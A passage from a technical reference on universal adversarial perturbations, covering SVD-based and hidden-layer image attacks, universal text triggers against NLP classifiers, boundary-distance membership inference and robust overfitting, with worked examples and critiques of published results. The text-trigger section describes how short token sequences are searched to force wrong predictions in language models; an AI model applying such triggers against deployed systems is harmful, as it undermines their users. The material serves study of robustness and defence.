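4. Compute the matrix's singular value decomposition (SVD) and keep the top right singular vector v.

The top right singular vector, v, is the unit vector that maximises Σ(uᵢ · v)², so it is the direction that best lines up with the individual attacks overall. The attacker scales v to the desired size. Kamath and colleagues try the method with three single-input attacks: the gradient of the loss, the fast gradient sign method and DeepFool. The two gradient attacks need true or predicted labels, while DeepFool needs only the network's predictions.

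A two-dimensional example is small enough to do by hand. Suppose DeepFool returns the perturbations (5, 0), (4, 3) and (−8, 6) for three inputs. Their norms are 5, 5 and 10, so the unit vectors are (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6). For a candidate direction v = (p, q), the sum of squares is

p² + (0.8p + 0.6q)² + (−0.8p + 0.6q)² = 2.28p² + 0.72q²

Since p² + q² = 1, the sum is largest when p = 1 and q = 0, and the method returns v = (1, 0). It could also return (−1, 0), which gives the same sum of squares.

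If each decision boundary is flat and each DeepFool perturbation just reaches it, a multiple c of v changes the first input's label when c is at least 5. The second input's direction is less well aligned with v, so c has to reach 5/0.8 = 6.25. The third input's direction points mostly the other way, and its label changes only when c is −12.5 or lower. So 6.25 times v changes the labels of the first two inputs, but no multiple of v changes all three. The SVD did not account for this conflict because squaring removed the minus sign, so the third input counted as if its direction pointed the same way as the others.

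On ImageNet, Kamath and colleagues computed their vectors from 64 validation images and tested the vectors on the validation set. Those 64 images make up only 0.13% of the set, so including them hardly affects the result. The table below gives the fooling rates at l-2 norms of 18, 32 and 64.

| Method, 64 images | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVD of gradients | 12%, 19%, 34% | 13%, 21%, 38% | 10%, 16%, 28% |
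| SVD of fast gradient sign | 10%, 17%, 31% | 10%, 17%, 30% | 9%, 14%, 24% |
| SVD of DeepFool | 12%, 20%, 37% | 11%, 19%, 33% | 10%, 17%, 29% |
| Iterative DeepFool | 11%, 20%, 36% | 11%, 19%, 31% | 9%, 16%, 28% |

According to the paper's abstract, its fooling rates are comparable to those of state-of-the-art universal attacks. This is true for iterative DeepFool when it also uses only 64 images, but iterative DeepFool does far better with more. With 10,000 training images and an l-2 budget of 2,000, it fooled VGG-16 on 90.3% of the validation images and VGG-19 on 84.5%.

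The norms here must be converted before they can be compared with the budget of 2,000 in the original experiments. Kamath and colleagues give the average image norm as 450, so a norm of 18 is 4% of the average, the same share as the original budget. They also say that pixel values run from 0 to 1, but 150,528 numbers in that range cannot have an l-2 norm above 388. The images had probably been standardised as these pretrained networks expect, which divides pixel values by about 0.225. If so, a norm of 32 is the nearest match to the original budget, and at that norm the SVD vectors fool the two VGG networks on 17% to 21% of images. By either conversion, the 64-image perturbations are much weaker than the standard benchmark's.

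The SVD method did about as well with batches of 64 images as with 128 or 1,024, so more images would not have closed this gap. Its weakness seems to come from using a single averaged direction.

The abstract also mentions 64 images for CIFAR-10, but the CIFAR-10 experiments used 100, 500 and 10,000 test images. On a ResNet-18 classifier, the vector from 100 images raised the error rate about as much as the vectors from 500 and 10,000. CIFAR-10's test set has 10,000 images, so the largest crafting set left no unseen test images for scoring. This doesn't affect the 100-image result much, since 99% of the test set wasn't used to craft that vector.

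Other researchers have used the same idea outside image classification. *Radio Signal Classification by Adversarially Robust Quantum Machine Learning* (2023) describes an attack by Sadeghi and Larsson that stacks perturbations of individual radio signals and takes their first principal component. Lei and colleagues apply the method to neural decoders, which recover a message from a noisy transmission. In one of their settings, a decoder got about one block in 1,500 wrong without an attack and one in 1,200 with random noise added. A principal-component perturbation with the same norm limit raised this to one in 160, and another universal attack raised it to one in 200. The method therefore exploits more than the network's general sensitivity to noise.

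### Disturbing a hidden layer

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, also used 64 images and got much higher fooling rates. They ignored labels and decision boundaries and searched for a perturbation that disturbs one of the network's hidden layers as much as possible.

Let f(x) be the output of the chosen layer. For a small v,

f(x + v) − f(x) ≈ J(x)v

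where J(x) is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output of the layer with respect to every pixel. The attacker maximises the total disturbance over a batch of images,

Σ ‖J(xⱼ)v‖_q^q subject to ‖v‖_∞ = 10

with q = 10 in most of the experiments. The solution is a generalised singular vector of the stacked Jacobians. (With the l-2 norm in both places, it would be an ordinary one.)

Storing the stacked matrix for one layer of VGG-19 would take about 30 terabytes, so Khrulkov and Oseledets never build it. They start from some vector v and repeatedly multiply it by the Jacobians and their transposes. Automatic differentiation can compute these products without building the matrices. Under the l-infinity limit, they keep only the sign of each entry at the end of every round, so the final perturbation moves nearly every pixel by the full 10 levels. They report that the whole computation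 takes about a minute for a batch of 32 images.

The best perturbations from 64 images fooled VGG-16 on 52% of the 50,000 validation images, VGG-19 on 60% and ResNet-50 on 44%. According to Kamath and colleagues, a plot in the same paper shows that iterative DeepFool fooled VGG-19 on 14% with the same number of images. They acknowledge that the paper's attack is stronger than their own, which they attribute partly to its search for the best layer and norm.

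That search complicates the claim about 64 images. Fooling rates range from 33% to 60% across the four VGG-19 layers that Khrulkov and Oseledets list, and they identified the best layer by scoring on the full validation set. An attacker with only 64 images could compute a perturbation for every layer but would have much weaker evidence for choosing among them. This may matter little in practice, because the same early layer did best in both VGG networks and an attacker could start there.

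The 64 images probably came from ImageNet's validation split. Khrulkov and Oseledets describe their sample as less than 0.15% of the dataset, in a sentence about the 50,000 images, and 64 is 0.13% of 50,000. Kamath and colleagues also read the paper this way, though Zhang and colleagues list the method among attacks with access to the training data. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) later extended the method to sparse perturbations, which leave most pixels unchanged.

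### What Theorem 1 guarantees

Kamath and colleagues support their method with two theorems. Theorem 1 concerns the ideal case, in which the attacker knows the attack directions for the whole distribution. Roughly stated, if the directions for most inputs lie close to one line, a perturbation along that line works almost as well as the individual attacks.

Let A(x) be the perturbation that the single-input attack finds for x, and let u(x) be the same vector scaled to length 1. Define the matrix

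M = E[u(x)u(x)ᵀ]

and let λ be its largest eigenvalue and v the matching unit eigenvector. Then λ is the average of (u(x) · v)², the squared cosine of the angle between an input's attack direction and v. It equals 1 if all the directions lie along a single line. In the two-dimensional example it is 2.28/3 = 0.76.

The theorem assumes that a perturbation changes the label of x whenever it reaches at least as far as A(x) in the direction of A(x), which holds if the boundary near x is flat. It then states that

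P(k(x + w) ≠ k(x)) ≥ P(k(x + A(x)) ≠ k(x)) − (1 − λ)/(1 − δ²)

for w = ±(ε/δ)v. Here ε is the norm of the largest single-input perturbation, and δ is a cut-off for alignment that the attacker may set anywhere between 0 and √λ. A low cut-off costs less in fooling rate but requires a larger perturbation.

If λ = 0.9, δ = 0.5 and a single-input attack succeeds on 95% of inputs, the loss is 0.1/0.75, or 13.3 percentage points, so the stated bound is 81.7%. The universal perturbation has norm ε/0.5, twice that of the largest single-input perturbation, so one input that needs a large perturbation can increase the norm used for every input.

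The proof first bounds g, the share of inputs whose attack direction is reasonably well aligned with v, meaning that |u(x) · v| ≥ δ. The squared cosine is at most 1 for these inputs and below δ² for the rest, so λ ≤ g + δ²(1 − g). Rearranging gives g ≥ (λ − δ²)/(1 − δ²), which is 86.7% in the example. At most 13.3% of inputs are therefore badly aligned, and removing them from the 95% leaves at least 81.7%. For each remaining input, the vector (ε/δ)v is long enough to reach the boundary.

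Because the condition |u(x) · v| ≥ δ uses an absolute value, it admits both inputs whose attack direction points along v and inputs whose direction points along −v. The first group needs the plus sign in w and the second needs the minus sign, but a universal perturbation must be one fixed vector. If the remaining 81.7% of inputs split evenly, either sign reaches only half of them. So for one fixed sign, the argument guarantees about 40.8%, and only if the attacker picks the better sign.

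A linear classifier shows that the lost half can be real. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, note that when such a classifier has two equally common classes, a single vector can fool only half of the inputs. For example, in the four-pixel classifier of cats and dogs from the start of this reference, a perturbation that lowers a cat's total enough to make it a "dog" pushes a dog's total further below zero. All attack directions for such a classifier lie on one line, so λ = 1, and Theorem 1 would guarantee the full success rate of the single-input attack. The theorem is therefore false if it is read as a claim about one fixed vector.

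Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues avoid the problem in their theorem for flat boundaries by stating explicitly that either v or −v changes the label. They call this a universal direction rather than a universal vector. The principal-component argument of Lei and colleagues has the same feature, because it allows a different multiple of the shared direction for each sample, including a negative one.

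The measured fooling rates on ImageNet do not depend on the theorem. An attacker can try both signs on the crafting set and keep the better one. Real networks may also be easier to fool than the flat model suggests. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues prove that a small universal vector with a fixed sign exists when the boundaries curve around the inputs along shared directions, and they find such directions in deep networks.

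A bigger limitation is that λ has to be large. With λ = 0.3 and the other numbers unchanged, the stated bound falls to 1.7% before any halving. Kamath and colleagues show that the singular values of real attack directions drop off after the first few, but having a few strong directions doesn't mean that any one of them has an eigenvalue near 1.

### Why a small sample can be enough

Theorem 2 covers the practical case, in which the attacker estimates v from m sampled inputs. Let M̃ be the average of u(xᵢ)u(xᵢ)ᵀ over the sample and ṽ its top eigenvector. Suppose the largest eigenvalue of M exceeds the second largest by at least γλ. Then for an accuracy τ smaller than γ, a sample of size

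m = O(r log d / τ²)

gives ‖v − ṽ‖ ≤ τ/γ with constant probability, once the attacker has matched the signs of the two vectors. Here d is the number of input values, and r is the trace of M divided by λ, a measure of how many directions the attacks spread over. Since the vectors u(x) have length 1, the trace is 1 and r is simply 1/λ.

The logarithm comes from the way random errors add up. Sampling makes M̃ differ from M, and the estimate of v goes wrong if the difference is large along any direction. The usual proof bounds the chance of this by something of the form

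d · exp(−c m τ²/r)

with c a constant. The factor d appears because there are d independent directions in which the sample could mislead. The exponential appears because a misleading average becomes rapidly less likely as the sample grows. To keep the product below a fixed level, m has to grow in proportion to log d. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and an ImageNet photograph has 150,528, which is 49 times as many, but the natural logarithm only rises from 8.0 to 11.9. All else being equal, the larger images need about one and a half times the sample.

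This explains why the requirement grows slowly, but it doesn't show that 64 images are enough. The O(·) hides a constant, and Kamath and colleagues say that their bounds are weaker than what they observe. The similar theorem of Lei and colleagues has its constants written out:

sin θ ≤ (4√2 L²/Δ) √(log(4d/η)/m)

where θ is the angle between the estimated and true directions, L is the maximum length of the vectors and Δ is the gap between the top two eigenvalues. For unit vectors from ImageNet-sized inputs, with λ = 0.9, a gap of 0.8 and η = 0.05, a sample of 64 gives a bound of about 3.6. A sine can't exceed 1 anyway, so this guarantees nothing. Getting the bound down to 0.5, an angle of 30 degrees, takes roughly 3,300 images.

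The theory behind the SVD method applies more directly to held-out data than to training data. Theorem 2 requires images drawn independently, with the classifier already fixed, from the distribution on which the attacker wants to fool it. Fresh held-out images meet this condition, but training images do not quite meet it because the classifier's parameters depend on them.

### Triggers for text

Nobody can add a faint pattern to a sentence, because text consists of separate words. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, therefore look for a universal trigger, a short sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or characters) that produces a chosen prediction when the attacker attaches it to any input. They minimise

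E[ℓ(ỹ, f(t_adv; t))]

where t is an input text, t_adv is the trigger in front of it, f is the model and ỹ is the label that the attacker wants. The length of the trigger takes the place of the perturbation budget.

The search begins with a placeholder such as "the the the". The attacker puts it in front of a batch of examples and averages the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding of each trigger token, which is the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. For a token with embedding e, the attacker then picks the vocabulary entry e′ that minimises

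(e′ − e)ᵀ ∇ℓ

This estimates how much the swap would change the loss without running the model on every word in the vocabulary. The attacker tests the best candidates on the batch, keeps the most promising sequences and repeats.

The loss uses the attacker's target label. True labels are needed only to restrict the crafting set to examples from the class under attack, such as positive film reviews. If the model is accurate, its own predictions could be used to select these examples about as well.

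The resulting triggers can be very short. Putting "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive film reviews reduced a sentiment classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%, even though Wallace and colleagues had excluded words that express sentiment. They also attacked models for SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Adding the single word "nobody" reduced one model's accuracy on pairs where one sentence follows from the other from 89.5% to 0.03%. Triggers for contradictory pairs were much less effective, lowering accuracy by 8 to 19 points on average.

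Later papers give conflicting accounts of the data used to find these triggers. In *MINIMAL*, which presents a way to find triggers without data, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) say in the introduction that the method of Wallace and colleagues assumes access to the training data and needs 9,000 training examples for SNLI. A table in the same paper attributes the same number to the validation set. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) use the method as a baseline. They generate triggers on the development (validation) set and report results on the test set.

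In the original paper, Wallace and colleagues state that they generate the triggers on the development set and evaluate them on the test set for each task, and they repeat this beside their SNLI results. The one exception is SQuAD, a set of questions about paragraphs of text, whose test set is not public, so they used 2,000 examples held out from the training data and evaluated on the development set. The method therefore used held-out data throughout, and the introduction to *MINIMAL* is wrong on this point. The 900 examples that *MINIMAL* counts for the film reviews also fit the size of the development set. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, give that dataset's splits as 8,544 training, 1,101 development and 2,210 test sentences, including neutral ones that the two-class version leaves out.

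Arockiaraj and colleagues say their results are directly comparable with those of Wallace and colleagues because both studies use the same dataset and split. But Arockiaraj and colleagues score triggers on the development set, and their triggers include openly negative words such as "sucks" and "lifeless". Their lower accuracy of 8.6% on positive reviews therefore doesn't show that the same attack had become stronger.

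Song and colleagues tested eight-word triggers crafted on development data with the method of Wallace and colleagues. The triggers reduced test accuracy from 89.0% to 15.5% on positive reviews and from 82.6% to 2.9% on negative ones.

A trigger computed from held-out text may work so well because that text has the same associations between words and labels as the training set. Wallace and colleagues found that their SNLI triggers matched words that are unusually common with one label in the dataset. "Nobody", for example, ranks highest for contradictions because of how people wrote the examples. Prepending "no", another such word, cut one model's accuracy to 2.3% on pairs where one sentence follows from the other, without any gradient search. A model learns these associations from its training set, but the same people wrote the development set under the same instructions, so an attacker can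 find them there too.

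## Why training inputs are often harder to perturb than held-out inputs

Training adjusts a classifier's parameters to raise the probability it assigns to the correct labels of its training examples. Held-out examples benefit only to the extent that they resemble the training examples. A classifier is therefore often more confident about training examples than held-out ones, and an attacker often needs a larger perturbation to change the predicted label of a training example. The difference is large in classifiers that overfit badly, but it can be too small to detect in accurate classifiers trained on large datasets.

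### Confidence and distance from the boundary

In logistic regression, a simple two-class classifier, confidence determines distance exactly. The classifier computes a score z = w · x + b and gives the positive class the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The decision boundary is where z = 0, and the l-2 distance from an input to that boundary is

|z| / ‖w‖ = |ln(p / (1 − p))| / ‖w‖

In logistic regression with weights w, an input with p = 0.999 is 6.91/‖w‖ from the decision boundary and one with p = 0.70 is 0.85/‖w‖ from it, so changing the more confident prediction takes a perturbation about eight times as large. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, predict a similar relationship in deep networks, which are almost linear near the data.

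The training loss, −ln p for a positive example, keeps falling as p approaches 1, so training continues to raise a member's score even after the classifier has its label right. A higher score suggests that the member is farther from the decision boundary but doesn't guarantee it. In a linear classifier, for example, doubling the weights w and bias b raises a probability of 0.70 to 0.84 without moving the boundary. In a deep network, the steepness of the score also varies from one input to another, so researchers have to measure the distances.

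### Distances measured in membership inference

Many of the measurements come from privacy research on membership inference, in which an attacker tries to determine whether an example was in the training set. Li and Zhang (2020), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, and Choquette-Choo and colleagues proposed similar attacks at about the same time. The attacker sees only predicted labels, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the example's label, and guesses that the example was in the training set if that perturbation is large. The same premise is still used for language models, for instance in *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025).

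Li and Zhang used four image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a set of traffic signs and a set of faces. For each dataset they trained six classifiers, M-0 to M-5, on progressively fewer images, because a classifier with less training data overfits more. On CIFAR-10 the training sets ranged from 3,000 images for M-0 to 100 for M-5. They ran HopSkipJump, a query-based attack, on equal numbers of members and non-members, with up to 15,000 queries per image. HopSkipJump starts from an image with a different label and moves along the decision boundary towards the original image.

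For M-5 on CIFAR-10, the mean l-2 distance was 1.0755 for members, almost ten times the 0.1102 for non-members. Li and Zhang also found that members needed larger perturbations in classifiers that overfitted more.

They checked this with a second measure, the certified radius, which is a distance within which no perturbation can change the label given by a smoothed version of the classifier. The smoothed version takes a majority vote over the classifier's predictions on many noisy copies of the input. The table gives the members' average certified radius divided by the non-members', so a value above 1 means that members have the larger radius on average.

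| Classifier | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Traffic signs | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-0 | 1.16 | 2.06 | 1.43 | 0.94 |
| M-1 | 1.29 | 1.68 | 1.67 | 1.53 |
| M-2 | 1.19 | 1.96 | 1.49 | 1.30 |
| M-3 | 1.52 | 1.07 | 1.24 | 1.17 |
| M-4 | 1.00 | 1.22 | 1.20 | 1.34 |
| M-5 | 2.00 | 1.96 | 1.21 | 1.12 |

Members have the larger radius in 23 of the 24 comparisons, but the differences are much smaller than the HopSkipJump distances suggest. The ratio for M-5 on CIFAR-10 is two, and for M-4, trained on 500 images, there is almost no gap (0.1036 against 0.1032). Li and Zhang conclude that the gap tends to grow with overfitting. CIFAR-10 shows something like that trend if you ignore M-4, but the other three datasets don't.

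### The effect of misclassified inputs

A classifier makes more mistakes on held-out inputs than on training inputs. Both studies set the distance of a misclassified input to zero, since it is already misclassified without any perturbation. These zeros lower the held-out average more than the training average, even if correctly classified inputs from both sets are equally hard to perturb.

The size of this effect can be estimated for M-5 on CIFAR-10 from the AUC that Li and Zhang report for an attacker who guesses "member" whenever the predicted label is correct. The AUC here is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, with ties counting as half. The attacker's AUC of 0.815 implies a gap of 63 percentage points between training and held-out accuracy. If M-5 labelled all of its 100 training images correctly, it misclassified about 63% of the held-out images.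 If the non-member mean of 0.1102 counts those images as zeros, the correctly classified non-members averaged about 0.30. Members would then be, on average, 3.6 times as far from the boundary as correctly classified non-members, rather than ten times.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues compare their attack, which uses an input's distance to the decision boundary, with a guess based only on whether the classifier labels the input correctly. On a CIFAR-100 classifier trained on 30,000 images, the guess identified membership correctly 83.5% of the time, and the attack 88.0%. Random guessing would score 50%, so the classifier's mistakes account for most of the attack's success. On a much more accurate classifier of handwritten digits, the figures were 53.2% and 57.8%, so distance added more than mistakes did.

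Xu and Tan (2023), in *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance*, removed the misclassified inputs and ran the HopSkipJump attack again.

| Classifier | Training images | Training accuracy minus test accuracy | AUC, all inputs | AUC, correctly classified inputs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 18 points | 0.698 | 0.629 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 28 points | 0.822 | 0.727 |
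| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 34 points | 0.784 | 0.672 |
| CIFAR-100 | 30,000 | 42 points | 0.832 | 0.719 |

About 60% to 70% of the advantage over chance remained, so mistakes explain only part of the difference between members and non-members.

Comparing only correctly classified inputs suits an attacker, who has no reason to perturb an input that the classifier already gets wrong. But it probably underestimates how much fitting moves training inputs away from the decision boundary. A classifier that has fitted its training set labels even the odd-looking members correctly, so the comparison includes them. It excludes many odd-looking non-members because the classifier gets them wrong, which leaves non-members that are easier to classify than average. A cleaner experiment would train one classifier with a given image and another without it, then measure the image's distance from the boundary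 in each.

Xu and Tan compare each image with copies of itself shifted by one pixel, which should be about equally difficult. On correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, an image's own distance to the decision boundary gave an AUC of 0.638, while the difference between its distance and those of its shifted copies gave 0.715. This is fairly good evidence that training moves the boundary away from the specific images in the training set. The effect should be weaker if the developer also trains on shifted copies, which Choquette-Choo and colleagues found made their boundary attack less successful.

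Xu and Tan also found that HopSkipJump often fails to find the shortest perturbation, because the result depends on the random starting image. For 93 of 200 images, the perturbation it found was more than 10% longer than the shortest known one. Many of the distances in the two earlier studies are therefore probably too large. But a more reliable search raised the AUC only from 0.629 to 0.638, so search errors did not cause the gap.

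### Classifiers with little or no gap

Two other studies found no clear difference in distance. *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2020) tested networks trained by other people, including two standard ImageNet networks. Among correctly classified inputs, the mean distance for a CIFAR-10 ResNet was 51.3 for training images and 50.3 for test images, with standard deviations of about 15. For Inception-v3 on ImageNet, the held-out images were slightly further away, with a mean of 218.6 compared with 212.4 for training images and standard deviations of about 64.

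They acknowledge that their distance estimate was crude. They followed the loss gradient until the label changed, then searched between the last two points. The estimates hardly depended on the classifier. Three CIFAR-10 networks with test accuracies from 77% to 95% all had mean training distances between 51.3 and 51.6, and even misclassified images had distances of around 50. A method this insensitive could easily miss a real difference between members and non-members.

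Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) used DeepFool, an attack that finds small perturbations, to measure how far images lie from the decision boundary in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*. They took measurements after every epoch (a pass through the training set) for classifiers of handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 images. Misclassified images were closer to the boundary. The average distance jumped after the first epoch and then declined for both training and test images, even as accuracy improved. They saw no significant difference between the two splits.

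So training can make a network more confident about an image while bringing the boundary closer to it. This can happen because the score can become steeper, much as doubling w and b raises confidence without moving the boundary.

Overfitting probably explains much of the disagreement between these studies. Li and Zhang trained on at most 7,000 images, and Choquette-Choo and colleagues deliberately used small training sets too. Xu and Tan still found a gap with 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, but their classifier was 18 points less accurate on test images than on training images. There is little direct evidence that training images are further from the boundary in the ImageNet networks used in most studies of universal perturbations.

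### Why confident inputs have small gradients

Confidence also affects attacks that combine gradients from many inputs, even when distances hardly differ. For a positive example in logistic regression, the loss is ℓ = −ln p. Since dp/dz = p(1 − p),

dℓ/dz = −(1/p) × p(1 − p) = −(1 − p)

The score's gradient with respect to the input is w, so

∇ₓℓ = −(1 − p)w

For a negative example the sign reverses, and p is again the probability of the true class. An input with p = 0.999 contributes a factor of 0.001 to a sum of gradients. One with p = 0.70 contributes 0.30, which is 300 times as much, although the first input is only about eight times as far from the decision boundary.

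In logistic regression every gradient lies along w, so among inputs of one class these factors change the length of the sum but not its direction. In a deep network with many classes the gradient is

∇ₓℓ = −(1 − p)(∇z_y − Σ q_k ∇z_k)

where z_y is the score of the true class, the sum runs over the other classes, and q_k is class k's share of the remaining probability. The factor 1 − p is the same as before, but the bracket now points in a different direction for each input. The inputs with low confidence therefore largely decide the direction of the average.

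Suppose an attacker averages the gradients of nine members with p = 0.999 and one non-member with p = 0.70. Making a certain pixel lighter would increase the loss on all nine members, while making it darker would increase the loss on the non-member. If the gradients for that pixel are equally large apart from the factor 1 − p, their sum is proportional to 9 × 0.001 − 0.30 = −0.291, so the attacker makes the pixel darker. It would take 300 such members to balance the one non-member.

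If the attacker takes the sign of each input's gradient before summing, the total is 9 − 1 = 8 and the pixel gets lighter. Dividing each gradient by its norm first has a similar effect, because 1 − p appears in both the gradient and the norm and cancels out. The SVD method of Kamath and colleagues normalises each perturbation this way, which removes the difference in scale between members and non-members. Taking the sign after averaging does not remove this difference, because the average is already negative. The fast gradient sign method on a single input avoids the problem, since no other inputs can outweigh that input.

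The imbalance is greatest at the start of an attack. As the universal perturbation grows, the model's confidence on the members falls and their factors rise, reaching 0.5 when p = 0.5.

This matters much more for some real classifiers than for others. Rezaei and Liu report the average confidence on correctly classified inputs, and one minus that average equals the average factor.

| Classifier | Confidence, training inputs | Confidence, test inputs | Average factor, training | Average factor, test | Ratio |
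|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 99.96% | 94.67% | 0.0004 | 0.0533 | about 130 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 99.97% | 98.77% | 0.0003 | 0.0123 | about 40 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 99.08% | 97.98% | 0.0092 | 0.0202 | 2.2 |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 83.99% | 81.85% | 0.1601 | 0.1815 | 1.1 |

Rezaei and Liu also tried to infer membership from the size and shape of the input gradient. Among correctly classified inputs, their accuracy was 70% on the CIFAR-100 DenseNet but only 52% on Inception-v3, and random guessing would score 50% on either.

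For an ImageNet network like this one, then, gradient scale gives little reason to expect universal perturbations crafted from training images to differ from those crafted from held-out images, but only experiments that use both can confirm whether they do.

### Robust overfitting

The gap between members and non-members is much clearer in classifiers that developers have trained to resist perturbations. In adversarial training, the developer perturbs the training examples throughout training and fits the classifier to the perturbed versions:

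minimise over θ the average of max J(θ, x + v, y) subject to ‖v‖ ≤ ε

The maximum is over perturbations v within the budget. A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of inputs it still labels correctly under attack.

During adversarial training, robust accuracy on test inputs often peaks soon after the first learning rate cut, then falls while robust accuracy on training inputs keeps rising. This is called robust overfitting. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found it on four image datasets, including ImageNet, and under both l-infinity and l-2 budgets. None of the remedies they tried did much better on its own than early stopping. According to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), the effect on CIFAR-10 is relatively mild at a budget of 2/255 and worse at larger ones.

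Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, attribute this gap to training images that a network cannot learn to classify robustly. They trained 60 ResNet-18 networks with six methods and evaluated each at its peak robust accuracy. All 60 misclassified the same 5,217 training images. For a larger architecture, the number was 1,559. They prove that, in a simplified two-layer network, pushing the classifier to be confident about such images makes it memorise noise specific to them. This noise eventually outweighs the useful signal, which makes new inputs easier to perturb.

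Recent methods reduce the gap without closing it. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo et al., 2026) compared eight variants of adversarial training on one architecture, using a ten-step gradient attack. Robust accuracy was higher on training images than on held-out images by 2.9 to 10.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 3.1 to 15.7 on CIFAR-100 and 8.7 to 19.7 on ImageNet. Adding 500,000 unlabelled images did not reliably narrow the CIFAR-10 gap, which still ranged from 2.0 to 10.8 points.

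Some gap in robustness between training and held-out inputs may be unavoidable. In *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove that a network can fit perturbed training data almost perfectly and still be robust on new inputs if the data are good enough, but that a gap remains.

### Evaluating on training inputs alone

An evaluator who attacks only training inputs will usually overestimate how well an adversarially trained classifier resists attack, and may also pick the wrong defence. In the ImageNet results of Luo and colleagues, robust accuracy on training images equals robust accuracy on validation images plus the reported gap. The perturbation budget is 4/255 in the l-infinity norm, and HICAT is the paper's own method.

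| Defence | Robust accuracy, validation images | Robust accuracy, training images |
|---|---|---|
| HICAT | 47.9% | 56.6% |
| DHAT | 46.8% | 56.4% |
| UIAT | 45.3% | 60.0% |
| AWP | 45.1% | 58.0% |
| CFA | 44.9% | 60.4% |
| SGLR | 44.5% | 64.2% |
| FSR | 44.3% | 58.5% |
| MART | 43.6% | 57.3% |

SGLR is the best defence by almost four points on training images but sixth on validation images. HICAT and DHAT are the two worst on training images and the two best on validation images. An evaluator who used only training images would also miss robust overfitting as it happened, because robust accuracy on those images keeps improving after the classifier has started to get worse on new ones.

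A white-box attack on an undefended classifier at a common perturbation budget succeeds on nearly every training and held-out input, so success rates barely differ between the two. Any difference in robustness appears in the size of the smallest perturbation that works. If the classifier has overfitted, an evaluator who uses only training inputs may overestimate that size for held-out inputs.

Validation images avoid most of these problems, though the developer may have used them to choose the version of the classifier under attack. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), for example, reports results for both the version that did best on a held-out validation set and the final version. The resulting bias is probably small, and an evaluator can avoid it by attacking test images that were not used in that choice.

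## How sample size and choice of split affect universal perturbations

With a recent method, a universal perturbation crafted from 500 images can be almost as strong as one crafted from 10,000. There is much less evidence on whether those images should come from the training set or held-out data, because researchers using the standard benchmark always craft perturbations from training images and score them on validation images.

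### Fooling rates on the crafting set and on new images

In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured each fooling rate both on the 10,000 training images they had used to craft the perturbation and on the 50,000 validation images.

| Network | l-2 budget, crafting set | l-2 budget, validation | l-infinity budget, crafting set | l-infinity budget, validation |
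|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.4% | 85.6% | 93.1% | 93.3% |
| VGG-F | 85.9% | 87.0% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| VGG-16 | 90.7% | 90.3% | 78.5% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 86.9% | 84.5% | 77.8% | 77.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.9% | 82.0% | 80.8% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 89.7% | 88.5% | 85.4% | 84.0% |

The crafting set has the higher rate in eight of the twelve comparisons, but the average gap is only 0.6 percentage points and the largest is 2.4. So with 10,000 images, the perturbation hardly overfits the images used to craft it.

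Two effects contribute to these gaps. The attack optimised v on the crafting images, which should raise the fooling rate on them. But the networks were also trained on those images, which may make the networks harder to fool on them. The table shows only the sum of the two effects. Both are probably small, because two large effects would be unlikely to cancel this closely in six networks and under two budgets.

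Shafahi and colleagues report a similar result for accuracy, using perturbations crafted by gradient ascent on 5,000 training images. The attack cut Inception-v1's accuracy on training images from 76.9% to 17.2%, or 22% of its original value. On validation images, accuracy fell to 28% of its original value. For VGG-16, it fell to 28% on training images and 32% on validation images, again relative to the original. The perturbations therefore worked slightly better on training images, but we can't tell from these figures whether this is because v overfitted its crafting set.

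An attacker without the training set needs to know how different sources of crafting images compare, but both experiments compare only the data used to score a perturbation.

### Fooling rates from 500 images

In the 2016 experiments, iterative DeepFool fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation images even when it used only 500 training images, less than one per class. With 10,000 images, it fooled the network on 78.9%.

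Later methods lose much less. DM-UAP, the method introduced in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, maximises

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ*(xᵢ* + v), yᵢ)

where yᵢ is the network's own prediction for the clean image xᵢ. The starred quantities are versions of the network's parameters and of the image that the attacker has altered slightly to lower the loss. For each mini-batch, the attacker does the following:

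1. Take ten gradient steps that fit a copy of the network more closely to the batch.
2. Take ten steps that alter the images so that the copy classifies them more confidently.
3. Update v to raise the loss of the altered network on the altered images.

The permitted alterations grow over 20 passes through the crafting set. The perturbation has to work on many slightly different networks and images, which probably makes up for some of a small sample's lack of variety.

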